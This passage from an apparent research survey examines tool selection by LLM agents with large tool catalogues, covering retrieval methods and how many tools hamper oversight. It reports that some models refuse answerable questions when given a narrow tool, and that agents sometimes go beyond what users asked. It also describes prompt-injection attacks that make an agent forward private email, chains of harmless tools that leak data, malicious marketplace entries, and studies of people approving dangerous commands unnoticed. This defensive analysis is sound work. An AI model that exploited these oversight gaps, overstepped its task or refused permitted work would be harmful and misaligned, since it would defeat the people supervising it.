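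The test method may partly explain the failures. Chen scored each possible function name instead of letting the model write its call. When the same models wrote freely, they named the right function 93% of the time, which suggests that many of the 198 failures would not occur in normal use. Picking by attention also lowered accuracy by 27 points on tasks with several steps.

Chen's results show that a small model can attend to the right tool and still reject it, but they don't show what happens in a long list. A chance rate of 21% implies about five tools per task, and the longest list in Chen's other experiments had 20. The attention boost worked on ten models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, but Chen could not test closed frontier models because their developers don't give outsiders access to attention weights.

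### Why more look-alikes could make matters worse

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect more mistakes with longer lists. It considers one useful item, whose attention score has an upper limit, and N items that could be mistaken for it, whose scores are random. The highest score among those N items tends to rise as N grows.

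Let p be the probability that a particular confusable item scores too low to draw attention away from the useful one. The probability that all N of them score too low is:

p × p × … × p = pᴺ

If the useful item has a 0.99 chance of outscoring each confusable item, and these chances are independent, it outscores all of them 90% of the time when there are 10 and 37% of the time when there are 100. To keep accuracy steady, the useful item's lead has to grow roughly in proportion to √(2 log N), where N is the number of confusable items. Going from 10 confusable items to 100 doubles log N, so the lead has to grow by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

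N counts only the items the model could mistake for the right one. Five hundred unrelated tools could therefore do less harm than five similar ones, which fits the *Mem2ActBench* results. Ghaffari and colleagues also tested three models on text of a fixed length and found that accuracy fell most when the distracting facts had the same format as the target.

Their theory assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed, which may not hold for similar tool definitions, and their experiments used facts in text instead of tools. Their theory and Chen's finding that the correct tool usually gets the most attention could both be right, because even the largest share of attention can be too small in a list of hundreds of tools.

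### Tools that the request does not need

Sometimes no tool in the list suits the request, and the model should answer without one or explain that it can't help. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on requests paired with a single unsuitable tool. The models called a randomly chosen unsuitable tool at most 0.16% of the time.

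Models are more likely to call an unsuitable tool when the details of the request fit its parameters. In one example, the user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. The models tested called unsuitable tools like this in 11% to 42% of cases. Adding four more matching details raised the highest rate to 90%. Replacing one matching parameter with one that the request did not mention cut the wrong calls by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. A longer list is more likely to include an unsuitable tool whose parameters fit the request.

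An unneeded tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that models could answer from general knowledge. They asked each question twice, once with no tool and once with a related tool that could not help. For instance, a question about an indefinite integral came with a tool that computes definite integrals. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one.

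| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool present | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Needless tool calls probably explain much of Llama's loss, but they can't explain Flash-Lite's, because Flash-Lite rarely called the tool. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues infer that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer.

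The effect of a short instruction supports this reading. When the system prompt explained that tools are optional and do not limit the model's general knowledge, correct answers rose to 88% across the six models. With the same instruction, however, GPT-OSS 20B used the tool for only 72% of the questions that needed it, down from 94%.

Paturi and colleagues tested one tool at a time, and models might not treat a list of 50 tools on many subjects as a restriction. They also asked each question only once per condition. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, so newer models may be too, but the experiment did not include any from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations.

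Training may explain some needless calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models misjudge which questions they can answer without a tool, and that rewarding only a correct final answer encourages extra calls because it doesn't penalize them. A more balanced reward cut unnecessary calls by 67% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

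### The order of the list

When two tools are equally suitable, their position in the list often decides which one the model calls. Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini pairs of identical listings, and both models chose the first one about 86% of the time. Li and colleagues gave five models two tools for placing an order that differed only in their names, and every model chose the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

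Models don't always prefer the first tool listed. In Wang's exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, but it always chose the first in the order-placing test. Which position a model favors therefore seems to depend on the details of the test as well as the model.

Order matters much less when the model has a good reason to prefer one tool. Wang found no effect of order for GPT-5.4-nano when one tool did not cover the region or language that the request needed. In Li and colleagues' test with a second recipient, the models chose the capable tool even when it came second. So order mostly affects which of several interchangeable tools the model picks. That matters to competing providers, and to a user if one of the tools costs more or handles data less carefully.

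Putting the most likely tools first helps only slightly. Gillespie and Perry estimate that it added about 2 points to the accuracy of their practical shortlist. In Chen's experiment, moving the correct tool to the top caused as many errors as it fixed, so accuracy stayed at 78.0%.

The order in which tools are listed can also distort comparisons between them. To control for this, *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between interchangeable tools, runs each request five times and rotates the list of five tools so that every tool appears in every position.

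### The length of the context

A long prompt can make a model less accurate even if nothing in it is confusing. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%.

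To rule out distraction, Du and colleagues masked the extra text so the model could not attend to it. Two small open models still lost between 8 and 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens, depending on the task. Larger commercial models usually lost less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematical word problems and nothing on simple sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the word problems.

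These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none of the tasks involved choosing a tool. Xu and colleagues found no clear drop in performance when they gave much newer models every tool in ToolSandbox. So length alone is probably a minor cause of wrong choices today, at least when the tool definitions fill only a small part of the context window.

Tool results can take up far more space than definitions. Microsoft managed to call 1,312 of the tools in its survey. Half returned 98 tokens or fewer, but 16 returned more than 128,000, and one averaged 557,766, which is more than half of a one-million-token context window.

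Servers also sometimes fail to mark a failed call as an error. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results not marked as errors described an error. One web-search tool returned only the text "error: job", which gives a model little basis for choosing another tool.

### What a shorter list would fix

Gillespie and Perry sorted GPT-5.4's wrong choices by type, once with all 584 tools visible and once with their practical shortlist of 20. The percentages are shares of all the tools the model chose.

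| Type of wrong choice | All 584 tools | Shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tool instead of a specific one | 19% | 4% |
| Tool from the wrong group | 14% | 17% |
| Similar tool from the right group | about 3% | about 3% |

The shorter list removed most mistakes where the model fell back on a general-purpose tool. It did not reduce the other two kinds, which partly explains why a confusion gap remains even with ideal retrieval. A retriever selects tools that resemble the request, so the 20 it returns may include most of the look-alikes.

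Showing the model fewer tools also reduces the number of tokens used by definitions and the number of unsuitable tools whose parameters happen to fit the request. But several of the other problems occur even in very short lists. Order effects and confusion between similar tools need only two tools, and one unneeded tool was enough to suppress correct answers. Chen's failures occurred with about five tools. Shortening the list also doesn't limit the length of a tool's results.

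Cutting the list from 584 tools to 20 helps most if it removes the tools that the model confuses with the right one. If two similar tools must both stay, the model needs a clear way to tell them apart, such as the exact workspace and region that Xu and colleagues stated in each request.

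## How a large tool set makes an agent harder to oversee

Long tool lists also make more work for the people responsible for an agent, who need to know what it can do, what it is about to do and what it has done. A person can read every definition, check each call and go through the log afterwards if the agent has five tools. When it has 584, few people will read the whole list, many approval requests will involve tools the reviewer doesn't recognise, and the log may record the same kind of action under several names.

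Showing the model fewer tools does not remove this work, because an overseer has to consider every callable tool, including hidden ones.

### Risk from combinations

Two tools that are harmless alone can do damage together. For example, an agent that can read private files and post messages can send those files to a stranger, which it could not do with either tool alone.

A set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools.

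| Tools | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 58 | 1,653 |
| 584 | 170,236 |

Most pairs are harmless, so this count is a better guide to the work of reviewing them than to the danger. If 20 of the 58 tools read private data and another 10 can send data outside the company, there are 20 × 10 = 200 risky pairs. Cutting the set to 48 tools by removing ten that read private data would halve that number, but removing the ten that send data instead would bring it to zero.

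*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations in the code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. Its program uses a language model to propose security flaws and then checks them against the code. The program reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 31% required a chain of tools. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of these by hand and confirmed 19 of 20 chains and 105 of 130 flaws in single tools. The harm did not occur in any of the 19 confirmed chains when they skipped the earlier steps and ran only the tool that had caused it.

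A reviewer who reads one tool's code at a time can easily miss a chain, because neither tool calls the other. The model or the user connects them while the agent is running. In some cases, one tool could get around a safety check in another tool on the same server. The 31% is a share of the program's reports, not of all servers, and 20 chains is a small sample. On the other hand, Zha and colleagues searched only for chains within a single server, and an agent connected to five servers can also combine tools across them.

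### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Nobody is likely to check 1,653 pairs one by one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a shortcut, which sorts an agent's abilities by the kind of access they give. It addresses prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read and the model follows them. Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

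- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- **C:** it can change state (by deleting a file, for instance) or communicate externally

Meta's example is an agent that reads incoming email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could instruct it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops this attack. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or have a person check each draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient. If a task requires all three properties, Meta says the agent needs supervision, such as human approval.

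Meta's rule extends an earlier idea by the software developer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because his own idea covered only data theft. Meta's rule also covers changes of state, which can cause other kinds of damage.

Under the rule, a developer answers three questions about each tool instead of one about every pair of tools, which comes to 174 answers for 58 tools. But a large set will usually have all three properties. Even a single GitHub server can have them if it reads issues written by strangers, reads private code and posts comments. When a set has all three, the developer has to restrict the agent or rely on human approval.

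The rule can also fail when several agents work together. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which each agent keeps the rule but the team as a whole breaks it, because one agent can read an untrusted document and pass its contents to another that can change state. The paper instead proposes mapping each agent's access and every path that text can take between agents. The team fails this check if both untrusted text and private data can reach an agent that can change state.

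Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, a coding agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong database.

### Tool count and capability

An agent whose only tool is a command line has no pairs of tools, but it can read and delete files, install software and send data over the network, limited mainly by the permissions of the account it uses. A hundred tools that each look up one type of record can do far less. A tool's name may not show how much it can do either. A tool called `run_query` might read one table or erase a whole database, depending on the permissions of its database account.

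A short permission rule can let an agent do a great deal. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can approve a type of command in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats a rule that allows every Python program as permission to run arbitrary code, much like a rule that allows every shell command. A rule that allows only a code formatter is much narrower.

Broad permission rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a practically equivalent rule allowing an interpreter such as Python. For these users, one such rule may matter more to oversight than dozens of narrow tools.

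A description of an agent is more useful if it lists what data the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send information, not only which accounts it can log in to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

### How often people approve

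Many products ask the user before an agent does something risky. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents tended either to interrupt the user often or to leave decisions to an automatic reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. An agent with more tools that can change things will probably interrupt the user more often or leave more decisions to the reviewer.

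Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These rates don't establish that people have stopped reading the prompts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether the user refused all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, or refused 30 harmless requests and approved every dangerous one.

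Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they do pay attention to some decisions. But plans may need changes more often than routine commands do, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention either.

A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

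This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, though the rate may differ in real work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support making the automatic reviewer the default. That reviewer isn't reliable enough to replace careful checking either. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

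People did better in an independent experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

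Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21% of the time. This suggests that many were judging the requests, and that some approved extra actions because they found them useful. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. That may partly explain why these participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, although the people and the dangers also differed.

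Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison with the other group is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later and everyone in that group saw only the actions their rules referred to them.

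Commands are harder to judge than plain descriptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. These prompts often show a command without its effect on the user's files. A command that runs a setup script is only a few words long, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script.

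### How approval changes with experience

People hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

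Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to stop an email or a deletion. The people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

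For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual attention may be lower.

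Users' attention also depends on the request. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Users can apply these rules of thumb only if the prompt makes the action's effect clear, which is harder when somebody else wrote the tool and the user has never seen it.

### Working out what the agent did

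People who can't check every action in advance may review the log afterwards, but even a complete log can be hard to interpret. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that each operation in a data leak can look legitimate, and that the leak is visible only in the flow of data between operations. An agent might read a customer's file and, after 40 other calls, create a public bug report. To recognise a leak, the reviewer has to check whether the report contains information from the file.

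Searching an agent's log takes longer when tools overlap. Tang and colleagues found 18 Gmail tools, and searching the log for only one of them could miss emails sent through the other 17. To check whether its agent sent any email, a team first needs a list of every tool that can send one, including general tools such as the command line.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 74% of practitioners said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they checked its reasoning trace or logs. Even so, 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what several agents working at the same time were really doing.

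### The case for many narrow tools

Some of these difficulties are an argument for having more tools. If an agent has separate tools called `search_email`, `read_email` and `send_email`, a developer can allow the first two and require approval for sending. The log will also show when the agent sent a message. An agent that does everything through the command line leaves a record of commands and scripts, which someone has to read to learn what the agent did.

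Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of respondents were more likely to grant read-only permissions, and 81% were more likely to grant access with clear limits. Anthropic's auto mode similarly keeps narrow rules that users have approved in advance but sets aside rules that would allow arbitrary code to run.

The number of tools is not a good measure of risk, because a hundred narrow tools can be easier to supervise than one general tool, provided that the agent doesn't have the general tool as well. But the model may confuse similar tools in a long list, and an agent can still combine narrow tools in harmful ways, such as reading private data with one and sending it with another. Supervision also depends on each tool doing what its name and description suggest.

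### Descriptions that outsiders write and can change

A developer who writes every tool for an agent knows what the code does. When the tools come from public MCP servers, strangers write the names, descriptions and code. Yan notes that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects.

A tool's description informs the user, but it can also influence which tool the agent calls, as Wang's experiment with praise showed. A hostile description could even contain instructions aimed at the model. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) shows that attackers can also manipulate tool retrieval.

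An overseer who approved a tool in March may not know what it does in June, because whoever runs the tool's server can change it at any time. They can send the harness a different definition, or leave the description alone and change the code behind it.

A tool can be hard to classify even when its description is honest. Yan built a program that used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools by their likely consequences and tested it on 120 tools, including many difficult ones. When Yan simulated rules that each banned one kind of action, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. It also classified some ambiguous tools inconsistently. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, which would probably be harder.

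Open catalogues filter out little by default. Jawad and Brunel report that several large ones require little more than a free account or a cheap domain to publish, and usually deal with abuse only after an agent has used the tool. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a audit of ClawHub, a marketplace of add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, by the security company Koi Security. The audit found 341 malicious entries among 2,857, or about 12%, and later reports raised the count to 1,184. This shows that an open marketplace can let in many malicious entries, but the add-ons differ from MCP tools, so the 12% is not an estimate for MCP servers.

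### Pinned versions, signatures and vetted registries

Pinning a version means accepting only the exact version that somebody has reviewed. If a server runs on the user's own computer, the pin can cover its code. For a server on the internet, the harness can store a hash of each tool definition and require a new review if the definition changes. But it can't detect changes the operator makes to the code if the definition stays the same.

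A digital signature on a tool definition lets the harness check who issued the definition and whether anyone has altered it since. However, a publisher can still sign a definition that is deliberately misleading or, even unknowingly, one for a tool with a security flaw.

A vetted registry adds a review before a tool becomes available. Easterbrook and Payne recommend that marketplaces test the servers people upload, publish the results and reject those that fail minimum criteria. They were mainly concerned with performance, and their example criterion is a maximum number of tools, but a registry could check security during the same review. Vetting doesn't make attacks impossible, but Jawad and Brunel note that an attacker would need something more, such as control of a trusted publisher's account.

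A company can use all three by admitting only reviewed tools, checking their signatures and pinning their versions. Someone then has to review every update, and an urgent security fix may wait in the same queue as a wording change. The workload depends on how many tools the company admits and how often they change, even if the model sees only a few at a time.

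## Choosing a short list of tools before the model sees them

A retriever can shorten the list of tools by comparing their definitions with the user's request and passing only the closest matches to the model. With a catalogue of 584 tools, a good retriever raised GPT-5.4's F1 by about 10 points, while a poor one lowered it by about 9 because the model can't choose a tool whose definition the retriever has left out.

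### Index, score and select

Before any request arrives, the system builds an index that stores each tool definition in a form that is quick to compare. When a request comes in, the retriever scores every tool in the index. It then sends the model the request and the k highest-scoring tools, where the developer chooses k.

*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* describes a PayPal system that indexes more than 2,000 tools and returns five by default and at most 20. In this system the model writes the query itself, which the next section covers. Adding a tool requires only a new index entry, without retraining the model.

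A shortlist changes only which tools are visible, not which are callable, and a new list for each message undoes the prompt cache.

### Matching words and matching meaning

BM25, a long-established search formula, scores a tool by the words it shares with the request. A shared word counts for more if few tools contain it. In the form that *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives, each word t in the request adds this amount to the score of a definition d:

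IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word appears in the definition. The constant k₁ (unrelated to the k above) controls how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score is reduced for long definitions. IDF measures how rare the word is. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of tools and n is the number that contain the word.

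Suppose a user writes "Let the team know about Monday's deadline", and the index holds three descriptions of eight words each:

- `send_email`: "Write and send a message to chosen people"
- `create_task`: "Give a team a task with a deadline"
- `reschedule_task`: "Set a new deadline for an existing task"

All three descriptions have the average length, and none repeats a word from the request, so each matching word adds exactly its IDF to the score. "Team" appears in one description and has an IDF of 0.98. "Deadline" appears in two and has an IDF of 0.47. `create_task` matches both words and scores 1.45, while `reschedule_task` matches only "deadline" and scores 0.47. The tool the user needs, `send_email`, shares no words with the request and scores 0.

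An embedding model compares meaning instead. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. For illustration, suppose they had two, one for how much a text concerns telling people something and one for how much it concerns managing work. If the request is (0.8, 0.6), invented embeddings for the tools could give these results:

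| Tool | BM25 score | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | 0 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.90 |
| `create_task` | 1.45 | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.82 |
| `reschedule_task` | 0.47 | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.68 |

With k = 2, BM25 would leave out `send_email`, so the model could only create or move a task. Embedding search would rank `send_email` first. But embedding search is weaker when a request contains an exact tool name or code, because a literal match is then the best clue. PayPal's system therefore runs both searches and merges their rankings, so a tool near the top of either has a good chance of making the list.

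### Five approaches to the same 584 tools

Gillespie and Perry compared several retrievers on their office assistant's full catalogue. These are GPT-5.4's F1 scores on requests that did not name a tool:

| What decides which tools the model sees | F1 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large), 20 tools | 52.5% |
| OpenAI's own tool search | 50.3% |
| A smaller retriever trained on tools (ToolRet-e5), 20 tools | 48.7% |
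| Nothing: all 584 tools are visible | 42.1% |
| BM25, 20 tools | 32.8% |

Embeddings also raised F1 by 11 points for GPT-5.1 and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

BM25 did worse than no shortlist at every catalogue size. Gillespie and Perry attribute this to office tools sharing much of their vocabulary. Words such as "email", "task" and "document" appear in the definitions of many services, so they do little to distinguish one tool from another. A request that doesn't name a tool may contain few other words to match. BM25 then fills the 20 places in the shortlist with tools that use the same common words, and may leave out the right one, which the model might have found in the full catalogue.

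Word matching can do much better where requests and definitions share distinctive terms. *LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers on SciToolEval, a set of scientific computing tasks. BM25's first ten tools included 86.4% of those needed, slightly more than the 84.1% for embeddings, though BM25 tended to rank them lower. On the MetaTool benchmark, Repantis and colleagues found that BM25 put the right tool first for only 33% of requests, against 60% for a small embedding model. Tool names in MetaTool can give little hint of what the tools are for. For example, one tool for questions about time dilation is called `reflect_notes`.

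Even the best shortlist sometimes leaves out every valid tool. With all 584 tools visible, GPT-5.4 chose no valid tool for 31% of requests. With the embedding shortlist, it chose no valid tool for 10% of requests when the list contained one, and for another 9% the list contained none. The shortlist was still worthwhile, because the share of requests with at least one correct choice rose from 69% to 80%.

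Shortlisting helped much less on the 731 requests whose target tools were present at every catalogue size, raising F1 at 584 tools only from 43.3% to 46.4%. Gillespie and Perry do not explain the difference. Every catalogue they tested included general tools such as web search, so these requests may have needed such tools more often, and a shortlist built on similarity may tend to leave them out in favour of other tools. The gain probably varies widely around the 10-point average, depending on the kind of request.

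### Requests from real users

Shortlisting helped at least as much, on average, with the 1,435 requests that Gillespie and Perry took from the assistant's users. With the full catalogue, the F1 scores were:

| Model | All 584 tools | Embedding shortlist of 20 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9% | 44.4% | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.2% | 46.0% | 9.8 |

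With the shortlist, the three models scored within two points of each other, which suggests that the shortlist then mattered more than the choice of model. When the catalogue had only 120 tools, the shortlist raised GPT-5.4's score by 10.7 points but raised the other two models' scores by less than 3 points each. When the shortlist was drawn from the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 chose at least one correct tool for 60% of the real requests and 80% of the synthetic ones.

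The labelling may bias the results slightly in favour of the shortlists. For each request, the linguists rated five tools that GPT-5.4 had picked. They could nominate others, but did so for fewer than 1% of the labels. If they overlooked a suitable tool outside the five, a model that chose it from the full catalogue got no credit.

### Why ordinary retrievers do poorly on tools

The retrievers in these systems mostly come from document search, and they do not transfer well to tools. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools drawn from more than 30 existing datasets. They scored retrievers by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right tools rank nearer the top of the first ten results. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8. BM25 scored 22.3, ahead of ColBERT, a neural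 retriever trained on web search questions, at 19.5.

Shi and colleagues give two reasons. First, requests and tool definitions have few words in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording was 0.06 in ToolRet and 0.27 in MTEB, a standard collection of retrieval tests. Second, the retrievers had learned to search documents for a passage that contains the answer, whereas a tool definition only describes a function that could produce it. Retrievers that did well on MTEB also tended to do better on ToolRet, so some of the skill carries over.

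The low scores are partly due to how the benchmark scores answers. ToolRet merges many datasets, but for each request it counts only the tools that the original dataset marked as correct, so an equally good tool from another dataset is scored as a mistake. Shi and colleagues argue that the marked tool is usually the most suitable, but with 43,000 tools to choose from, many rejected answers would probably have worked.

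Adding a sentence about the kind of tool needed raised NV-Embed-v1's score to 42.7 and BM25's to 36.5. However, GPT-4o was given the correct tools when it wrote these sentences, and a real system would not have that information.

Shi and colleagues found that training retrievers on tool data improved how they ranked tools and helped the models that used them complete more tasks. The training set had more than 200,000 examples, each pairing a request and its correct tools with ten wrong tools that NV-Embed-v1 had ranked highly. Training moved the request's embedding closer to those of the correct tools and further from those of the wrong ones.

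ToolRet-e5, the third entry in Gillespie and Perry's comparison, is one of these trained retrievers. It performed worse than OpenAI's general embedding model, perhaps because its training data covered mostly APIs rather than office tools. The training still helped, since the same retriever without it did worse than showing all 584 tools. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) reports that a retriever trained on one tool benchmark, ToolBench, is hard to apply to others. A developer choosing a retriever should therefore test it on the agent's own tools and requests.

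### Tools that the request never mentions

A retriever that compares each tool with the request can miss tools that the task needs but the user has no reason to mention. In an example from Li and colleagues, the user wants to change an alarm. Embeddings rank `phone.update_alarm` first, but `phone.login`, which has to run before it, comes 28th. A list of the top 15 tools would leave out the login tool.

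In their tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps, tasks needed about eight tools on average. A list of 15 tools had room for all of them in a typical task, but BM25 found only 20.0% of the needed tools and embeddings found 28.7%.

LIBRA works out dependencies between tools before any user makes a request. It runs the tools in a sandbox and passes the output of one tool to another. If the second tool works with that output and fails without it, LIBRA records that the second depends on the first. A separate test covers tools that change something, such as whether the user is logged in, instead of returning a value. When a later request brings up `phone.update_alarm`, which depends on `phone.login`, LIBRA averages the two tools' similarity scores and uses the average as the score for `phone.login` if it is higher than the original.

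This raised the share of needed tools found on AppWorld to 40.7%, so the lists still missed more than half. Li and colleagues measured only the lists, not whether an agent could finish the tasks with them. An agent that can search again when a call fails (the subject of later sections) depends less on the first list.

### How many tools to show

A longer list is more likely to include the right tool, but it also gives the model more chances to pick a wrong one. In Gillespie and Perry's tests, F1 stopped improving at about 10 tools and was no different between 20 and 50. They used 20, which gave the embedding search a recall of 93% while showing the model 3.4% of the catalogue.

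Repantis and colleagues look for a length that suits each request. They measure a shortlist with bits-over-random, which compares how often it includes a right tool with how often a random list of the same length would:

bits-over-random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the observed rate and P_rand is the rate for random lists. If one tool out of N is correct, P_rand is k/N. Each extra bit means the retriever does twice as well relative to chance.

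They trained a small program to read down BM25's ranking and decide after each tool whether to stop. It earned a reward if the list contained the right tool, and the reward was larger for a shorter list. On 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, its lists averaged about 7.4 tools and included the right one for 90.3% of requests. Always showing 50 tools achieved 90.8%. Treating the average length as if it were fixed gives approximate scores:

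- About 7.4 tools: P_rand = 7.4/370 = 0.02, and log₂(0.903/0.02) ≈ 5.5 bits
- 50 tools: P_rand = 50/370 = 0.135, and log₂(0.908/0.135) ≈ 2.7 bits

The 43 extra tools therefore added almost nothing, but this result depends on a weak retriever. When Repantis and colleagues replaced BM25 with embeddings, a fixed list of five tools included the right one 97.5% of the time. The program now stopped after 1.4 tools on average and included the right one 85.0% of the time.

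Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more accurately from lists of varying length than from a fixed list of five tools, but that comparison excludes requests where the right tool was missing from the list. The next table includes those requests, and its last column applies the formula above to the published figures.

| List | Right tool on the list | Chosen when on the list | Chosen, all requests | Approximate bits |
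|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| Varying, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

The fixed list of five did slightly better than the varying lists over all requests, by about two of the 120 test requests. Part of the 6-point gain in choosing the right tool comes from an easier mix of requests, because when the shorter lists contained the right tool, BM25 had usually ranked it first. The fixed list would have scored about 90% on the same mix, rather than 87.1%.

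As values in one of the last two columns rise, values in the other fall. Bits-over-random is highest for a list of one tool, the length that served users worst. The measure can show when a list has grown without including more of the right tools, but a developer who maximised it would make lists too short.

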